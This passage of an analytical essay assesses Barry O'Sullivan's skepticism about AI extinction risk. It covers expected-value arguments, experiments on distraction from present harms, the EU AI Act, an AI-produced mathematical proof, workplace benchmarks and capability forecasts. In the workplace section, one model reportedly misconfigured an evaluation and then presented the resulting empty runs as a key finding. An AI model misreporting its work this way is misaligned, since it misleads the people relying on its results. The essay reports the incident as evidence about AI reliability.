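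The explanation that the warnings are marketing fits chief executives better than professors such as Hinton and Bengio. Even for the companies, it is unclear whether the warnings are profitable, since a warning that attracts investors may also attract regulators. And even if a company profits from a warning, the warning may be true. The experts in Brennan's report also questioned Anthropic's evidence, which is a more useful criticism because it bears on whether the danger is real.

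The Journal also printed a kinder view from Patricia Scanlon, then Ireland's AI ambassador, who thought the signatories had used extreme language because nobody would otherwise have listened to the case for regulation. On this account, they exaggerated to restrain the industry.

### Small chances and large losses

O'Sullivan puts climate change first because it is already doing damage. The signatories' case rests on multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one disaster has a 50% chance of killing 100 million people and another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 50 million for the first and 80 million for the second, although the first is fifty times as likely. Many people would give extinction even more weight because nobody would be left to recover and no later generations would live. Where to spend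 additional money also depends on how far it can reduce each danger.

The argument depends on a probability that nobody has measured. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio proposed averaging a range of values, for example from a poll of experts in several fields. If nine experts in ten said zero and the tenth said 10%, the average would be 1%, as in the example above. A skeptical majority is therefore not enough to rule out the risk. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI posed an existential risk, three said no, but the other two would still count toward Bengio's average.

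The skeptic answers that an average of guesses is still a guess. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no record of past superintelligences. Shaw (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*, reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has called Hinton's 10–20% unscientific. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, but the criticism is serious. If people may pick any probability they like, a large enough disaster will always outweigh every other concern, however far-fetched it is. Philosophers know the problem from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God.

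Bengio rejects the comparison with Pascal. Hinton's 10% is certainly not the tiny probability that the comparison assumes, and most people would not board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. This shows that a 10% risk would be serious, but not that the risk is 10%. Still, the lack of a sound basis for the figure is no reason to set the probability at zero, and O'Sullivan's suggestion that superintelligence may be more than a century away has no better statistics behind it.

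In such a case, Bengio advises precaution, even if a cure for cancer comes a little later. Scanlon made a similar argument to The Journal, using a comparison with climate change. If people who want to cut emissions turn out to be wrong, she said, the worst result is a cleaner planet. Her comparison reverses O'Sullivan's, but it is inexact. Climate scientists can point to rising temperatures and well-tested physics, and delaying a useful technology does more harm than she suggests.

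The choice between the two dangers is partly false. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority "alongside" other risks, so people can sign it and still rank climate change higher. Its signatories include the well-known American climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Bengio thinks threats to democracy and human rights also deserve much more attention than they get. He finds it odd to ask people to stop talking about one danger for the sake of another, when nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet in case they distract from child labour.

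## What the evidence shows on distraction and on AI progress

In his comparison with climate campaigners, Bengio assumes that people can worry about one danger without neglecting another. O'Sullivan thinks that with AI they do neglect the other. Researchers can test both this view and his claims about the pace of AI, on which his arguments about capability and priority depend.

### Public concern

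Extinction warnings could distract people in at least three ways. They could make the public less concerned about present harms, displace media coverage of those harms, or divert money and lawmaking away from them. O'Sullivan has not said in any known interview which he means, though the "inadequate focus" he complained of in his 2026 evidence sounds more like the second or third.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first possibility in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the items differed in content but not in tone. Each participant read five items on one theme (existential threats, immediate risks or benefits), except for a control group that read none. The first experiment, in February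 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the change in the average rating among people who read about existential threats. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of comparisons, of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

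| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
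| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven rose, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. The other fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment. That drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for O'Sullivan's view, but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one.

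Participants could rate both dangers highly, though, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. They also read five items, not years of coverage. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments could not measure what is lost when an editor drops an article on biased hiring software to make room for one on extinction, a loss O'Sullivan may well have in mind. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

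Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract much from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who want AI regulated might therefore do better to talk about the subjects O'Sullivan raises, even if they worry more about extinction.

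### Media, money and lawmaking

The second version of the claim is about what editors publish. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. This shows that the theme is common, but not that it replaced other coverage. Coverage of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT, so articles on bias could have become a smaller share of the total while growing in number. A fair test would count articles on existential risk and on present harms before and after May 2023, and estimate how many on present harms would have appeared without the warnings. In a small example of the opposite effect, Silicon Republic interviewed O'Sullivan about the extinction statement and published his views on fairness and accountability.

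Existential-risk research diverts money only if that money would otherwise have gone to other AI work. A foundation diverts money if it cuts its grants for work on algorithmic bias to pay for research on controlling superintelligence. But if a new donor who cares only about extinction pays for the same research, bias researchers lose no money, even though their share of total funding shrinks.

Some critics say the diversion happens when governments and companies decide which problems to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The reviewers accept Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, but they consider the effect on funding, expertise and regulators'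 attention an open question. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* contains the sharper complaint that wealthy countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

The same article reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The Lords added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. So at least one legislature had heard the distraction claim and was alert to the risk.

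The EU's AI Act is a better test because it became law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the pause letter. The draft already banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for others, including software that ranks job applicants. It put no special duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but legislators added some before the EU adopted the law in 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

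Between the draft and the final law, legislators also lengthened the list of banned uses, which suggests that these additions did not crowd out rules on present harms. They outlawed most software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. They kept the draft's ban on police scanning faces in public in real time, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack, and allowed searches of recorded footage under conditions, much as O'Sullivan had predicted in September 2023. The duties on the largest models also cover more than extinction, since the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and disinformation among the systemic risks, alongside loss of control.

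This counts against the claim that extinction warnings push present harms out of the law. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the warnings weaken laws on present harms, because nobody knows what the Act would have contained without them. The EU was also a favourable case because it had a draft on present harms, informed by O'Sullivan's expert group, before the warnings began. A government that started from nothing in 2023 might have chosen differently. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the rules for high-risk uses, its reasons were unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, neither of which concerns extinction.

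### Mathematics

O'Sullivan told Walsh in October 2023 that AI systems at the time "can't really do mathematics". On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounts the history in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).

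A spinning globe moves every point except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the motion carries into itself. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation has one. The invariant subspace problem is whether the same is true in Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but infinitely many dimensions, and which physicists use constantly. Mathematicians proved in 1954 and 1973 that it is true for certain well-behaved transformations. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that it is true in Hilbert space, but withdrew it when a gap was found.

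Claude's paper answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a transformation of Hilbert space that has no invariant subspace apart from the zero point and the whole space. The construction begins with simple transformations of finite spaces, extends them to larger and larger ones and takes the limit. The proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that another invariant subspace exists. An internal research model found the counterexample on 14 November, drawing on an OpenAI result from October about an easier, related question. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped to improve the wording. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside rebuild of the computer-readable proof passed three separate checkers, and that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space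 problem.

O'Sullivan was describing the chatbots of 2023, which often got simple sums wrong, so the proof does not make his remark unfair for its time. It does undermine the expectation that such limits would last. A month before the remark, he had told Fox that AI had already learnt from all the available information and that little more remained. Three years later, a model answered a question that specialists had been unable to answer for decades.

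O'Sullivan could reply that the model still does not understand what it has proved. If so, he can no longer use a lack of understanding to predict what a system will be unable to do, as he had done.

### Ordinary work

O'Sullivan's doubts about AI's everyday reliability are better supported. In November 2025 the Irish Examiner reported his view that it was "foolhardy" to think AI was anywhere near able to complete even basic, mundane tasks successfully every time. Only "foolhardy" is a direct quotation, but the important point in the paraphrase is that AI is not close to succeeding consistently.

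In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to an employee, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

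A careful junior researcher would catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

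Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, as well as the professional a client paid to do it. The best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The Center is also the organisation behind the extinction statement, yet this is some of the better evidence for O'Sullivan's view of what AI can do at work. The trend supports him less, because the best agent scored only 2.5% when the index began.

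These results support O'Sullivan on reliability, which is part of his definition of AGI. But most of the tasks that the models failed were skilled work, not the basic and mundane kind he mentioned. Fable 5.1 usually gets the simplest task at Epoch, making a basic chart, right the first time. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

Unreliability also matters less in work where mistakes are easy to catch. A mathematician can let a system fail a thousand times and keep the one proof that passes a checker, while an employer who has to inspect every chart for hidden mistakes benefits much less.

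### Forecasts

O'Sullivan's November 2025 forecast about superintelligence is still open. Other forecasters have since published dates, but for different milestones.

The most aggressive forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives a much later date.

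| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan, November 2025 | Superintelligence | "certainly not in 20 years, maybe not even 100" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
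| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

Only O'Sullivan's forecast is for superintelligence itself. The second milestone of Lifland and colleagues comes closest, but it requires AI to be better than the top experts, not far better. The institute's milestone is lower. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall. Most of the experts would therefore not be surprised if O'Sullivan were right about the next 20 years, but they would not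 share his certainty.

The survey closed in May 2026, and one of its short-term forecasts already looks too low. The institute asked respondents to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

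Lifland and colleagues had more recent evidence, but they relied heavily on one piece of it. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most bullish model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. A surprise of that size is a reason both to expect faster progress and to doubt the model. They say they published quickly and could not establish why the model had been wrong. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on the model alone, though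 it does depend on the trends continuing.

### Capability and the chance of extinction

O'Sullivan called AGI "science fiction" in 2023, and two years later he said the same of Hinton's scenarios. This reply rejects the argument that AI could cause extinction at its first step, so it works only while the necessary machines are far away. If AI might outperform top experts within a few years, a skeptic also has to answer the later steps, about whether such a system would pursue the wrong goals and whether people could stop it.

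An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those steps. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing extinction. The overall risk is 0.5%. If new results persuade that person that superintelligence is 80% likely, the risk rises to 4%. If they had instead put the chance of it causing extinction at one in 10,000, the risk would also rise eightfold, but only from 0.001% to 0.008%. A proof about Hilbert space might change the estimate of whether superintelligence will arrive, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would cause extinction.

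Lifland and colleagues think the second number is high, and warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher do what its developers intend. A skeptic could accept their dates and still reject that judgement, but would have to argue from how such systems would behave and how well people could control them. O'Sullivan has done this only briefly, when he told the children's committee that the technology is a lump with a battery.
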